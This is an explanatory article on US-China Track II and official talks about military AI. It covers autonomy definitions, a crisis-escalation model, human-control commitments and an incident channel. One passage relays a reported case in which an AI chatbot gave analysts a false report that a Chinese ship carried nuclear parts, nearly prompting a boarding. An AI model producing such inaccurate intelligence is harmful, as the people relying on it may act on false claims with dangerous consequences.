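The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the best-documented unofficial US-China talks on military AI since October 2019. Participants have published definitions, a model of how an AI crisis unfolds and a list of possible safeguards. Washington and Beijing have since agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that they need a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both ideas appeared first in the participants' publications, but it is much harder to show that the governments took them from there.

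### What a dedicated dialogue produces

The two teams meet in neutral countries, with funding from two private organisations. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from early 2024, reports that by their ninth meeting they had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should respect the laws of war and remain under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear point is the most precise, since "appropriate" lets each side decide how much oversight is enough.

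The teams also began a glossary. In Munich on 18 February 2024 they discussed the first six entries, including lethality, autonomous weapons systems, and the difference between autonomy and automation. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published and did not try to negotiate shared ones.

American and Chinese official definitions can differ widely. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China reserved the term for lethal weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall order would be autonomous by the American definition but not by the Chinese one. If the two governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" without settling on a definition, each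 would be banning a different set of weapons.

### How AI could turn a mistake into a clash

China warned in an official 2021 paper that military AI might deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). One reason is that software can sort radar tracks and recommend targets in seconds. A commander who believes the other side's software is faster has an incentive to act before anyone has checked the data.

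Another risk is misplaced trust in a decision-support system. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, relays a CNN report that during the conflict with Iran that spring, an intelligence analyst at US special operations command used an AI chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it did not hold up. CNN cited four sources, but the Pentagon would not comment and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter.

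If the account is right, people made every decision. They requested the report, believed it and ordered the operation. One person's scepticism prevented the mistake, and a rule that humans must decide would not have done so.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, warned in May 2026 that a country might mistake an AI system's malfunction for a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

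*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson's paper from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Her model is abstract, but it can be illustrated by combining two risks that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua mentions separately in a reply: an autonomous drone misidentifying a target and unintended escalation in contested waters.

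1. **Initiation.** A drone on patrol classifies another country's coast guard boat as a hostile craft. The cause may be an error in the model that engineers can find, an error that they cannot trace, or a natural disturbance that distorted the signal. The software may also be working properly. Somebody may have tampered with the drone, or an officer may have used it without permission.
2. **Action.** The drone fires. The boat's government sees only this, not the cause.
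3. **Effect.** The shot kills members of the crew and disables the boat.
4. **Response.** The boat's government can rescue the survivors and limit the damage, engage the forces it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it sends AI-enabled systems of its own, they may also fail, and the cycle starts again with both sides on alert.

The drone's owner has its best chance of stopping this between the third and fourth phases, by explaining what happened. But if its engineers cannot trace the error, it can only tell the other government truthfully that it does not know why the drone fired. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a failure from a hostile act, and he suggests that militaries keep detailed error logs. The logs would help the drone's owner, but the other government would be looking at evidence from the country it suspects.

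### Which dangers to govern first

Sisson argues that the two countries need to agree on how to rank these dangers before they can choose what to govern, and she offers three methods. They could rank by risk, which she defines as an event's probability multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system, such as surveillance or command software, might cause a crisis. Or they could start with whatever is closest to military use.

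The risk formula is the most familiar method, but nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities. If a false warning of nuclear attack would do a million times as much harm as a drone collision, the false warning should take priority unless it is more than a million times less likely, and no one has the data to tell. A count of scenarios misses those nobody has imagined, and a ranking by readiness depends on forecasts that need constant revision. Sisson concedes there is no basis for preferring one method. Sun considers ranking by readiness the most practical, with separate monitoring of immature technologies that might suddenly come into use.

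In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy until 2023, doubts that ranking is the hardest part. He writes that the same AI software may be used in civilian and military networks, and that an observer can rarely tell whether a particular drone or satellite uses AI at all. Inspectors could count missiles, but to verify limits on AI they would have to examine the software, which neither military is likely to allow. Kahl therefore proposes eight "no-regrets" measures that do not depend on inspection, such as advance notice of exercises with drone swarms.

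Sun would insist on human control over nuclear command and the identification of targets in lethal operations, while allowing some surveillance and logistics software to run by itself. A person would have to either approve each action (what specialists call "in the loop") or supervise the system and be able to stop it ("on the loop"). But he warns that in many systems the person only gives formal approval and has little real opportunity to intervene.

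Xiao (2025) raises a more political objection in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, arguing that the two countries are caught in a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look threatening to the other and leave both less safe. Her examples include American investment screening, tighter export controls on critical technologies and the blacklisting of Chinese firms. Washington justifies these steps on national security grounds, but Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. She writes that confidence-building measures "require efforts to move beyond the security dilemma", which she argues is possible only by rebuilding basic trust.

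That sounds circular, since governments adopt such measures because they lack trust. Lonergan defines them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. The United States and the Soviet Union used them during the Cold War. Xiao's advice partly answers the objection. She would start with less sensitive areas, such as safety principles and best practices, and move forward in small steps. The risk is that the two sides stay there and never get to discussing weapons.

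Both Tsinghua scholars want "red lines", but they mean different things. Sun means military uses of AI that both countries would forbid. Xiao means subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on, which each country should define and then stop expanding. An American who heard both proposals could easily confuse them, which is a good reason to have the glossary.

### What the governments agreed, 2023 to 2026

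Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed official AI talks in November 2023, and their governments held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. In separate readouts, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording covers the final decision but not the software used to detect a launch or inform a president of what is happening. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

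The official AI talks then lapsed for two years. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to happen. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, evidently not counting the Geneva talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry placed the new talks under the existing mechanism for trade consultations, which seems an unlikely place to discuss weapons.

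During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. This time both sides published the commitments. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to artificial intelligence throughout, whereas the White House described the dialogue as one on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The two terms may be meant as synonyms, but an American official might not consider a simple boat-recognition program superintelligence, even though it could sink a boat.

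ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists faster work on military crisis communications separately from the AI channel. The governments may therefore expect officers to use a military line for a rogue drone and civilians to use the new channel for a rogue commercial model, but they have not explained the division. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, or whether one side can set the threshold for an alert. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

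Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He did not promise anything specific on weapons.

Ten days later Bessent went further, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi, who had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in full. He began with "any military decisions" but then ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", and ended by saying that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The narrower wording might not cover a single drone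 on patrol, like the one that begins the example above.

China's account confirms neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention armed forces or the incident channel. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described but chose not to publish it, or Bessent applied a general phrase to military decisions.

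Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. Sun had proposed in May that Russia and other nuclear powers join the commitment on human control, and the meeting was an obvious opportunity for Russia to do so. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks, with no time frame, but does not report that Russia or any other nuclear power joined the commitment.

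As of late November 2026, the Lima wording on nuclear weapons is the only commitment on military AI that both governments are known to have published. The wider commitment is known only from Bessent's account. It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

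Kahl's eight measures give a rough way to judge how far the governments have come.

| Kahl's proposal | Closest official step known by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A joint classification of failures and incidents | None |
| Shared definitions of dangerous AI-enabled military actions | None |
| Exchange of testing principles and documentation for military AI | Bessent expected an exchange on testing advanced models, with no mention of military systems |
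| Notice of AI-enabled military exercises, and a report on safety lessons afterwards | None |
| Standard procedures for communicating when a military system has unintended effects | Incident channel agreed in September; military coverage unclear |
| Protection of official channels against AI-generated fakes | None |
| Human authorisation for any use of weapons in routine encounters | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement, which may cover only major operations |
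| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command | None; the Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons |

### Did the unofficial talks influence any of this?

Brookings, which took part in the talks, says the teams worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. It does not claim that the teams wrote official policy.

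The nuclear commitment is the teams' best case for having influenced policy. They had published their common understanding at least six months before Lima, and the official wording is close to theirs. But the United States had already committed to human control of nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so American officials did not need Brookings to suggest the principle. They might have needed to know whether Beijing would accept it. Years of conversation with well-connected Chinese scholars could plausibly have given them some idea, which is the kind of help Track II exists to provide. No known public statement by either government confirms this.

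The evidence is weaker for the incident channel. Kahl had proposed procedures for reporting unintended effects. In May 2026 Xiao called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, as did Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai two days later. By then the idea was common among specialists, and American officials could have heard it from many sources.

Huxiu offers a rival explanation for the channel, the near-boarding of the cargo ship. CNN published the story on 18 September, negotiators discussed AI on the 20th, and the governments announced the channel on the 26th. Like the NCAFP's claim about the May summit, this explanation is weak because it infers a cause from a sequence of dates. The publication date also may not matter much, because if the incident happened, the Pentagon had known about it since the spring.

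Participants in the unofficial talks accept the sceptics' objection that experts who cannot commit their governments are no substitute for officials who can. They wrote in 2024 that Track I and Track II should "inform one another", and they listed subjects for officials to take up. They kept working while official AI talks were frozen, but the freeze lasted two years despite their efforts, and only a government can staff an alert line or change the orders for a drone patrol. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before an emergency, much as Daniels's audit favoured regular contact between officials.

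A more serious objection is that such talks might leak sensitive knowledge. An expert who explains how a targeting system fails also shows a rival how to defeat it. Kahl acknowledges that the transparency needed to build confidence may expose weaknesses and invite espionage. The Chinese side has reason to share this fear, since Jeannette Chu recommended dialogue to Americans in July partly because it would show where China is vulnerable.

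The participants restrict what they exchange. Their glossary uses definitions that the governments had already made public, and Kahl proposes that the two militaries share their documentation and their principles for testing AI, but "not code". These limits probably prevent the most dangerous details from being shared. They also mean that a Chinese officer could learn how the Pentagon says it tests a drone and still not know whether the one approaching his ship will work.
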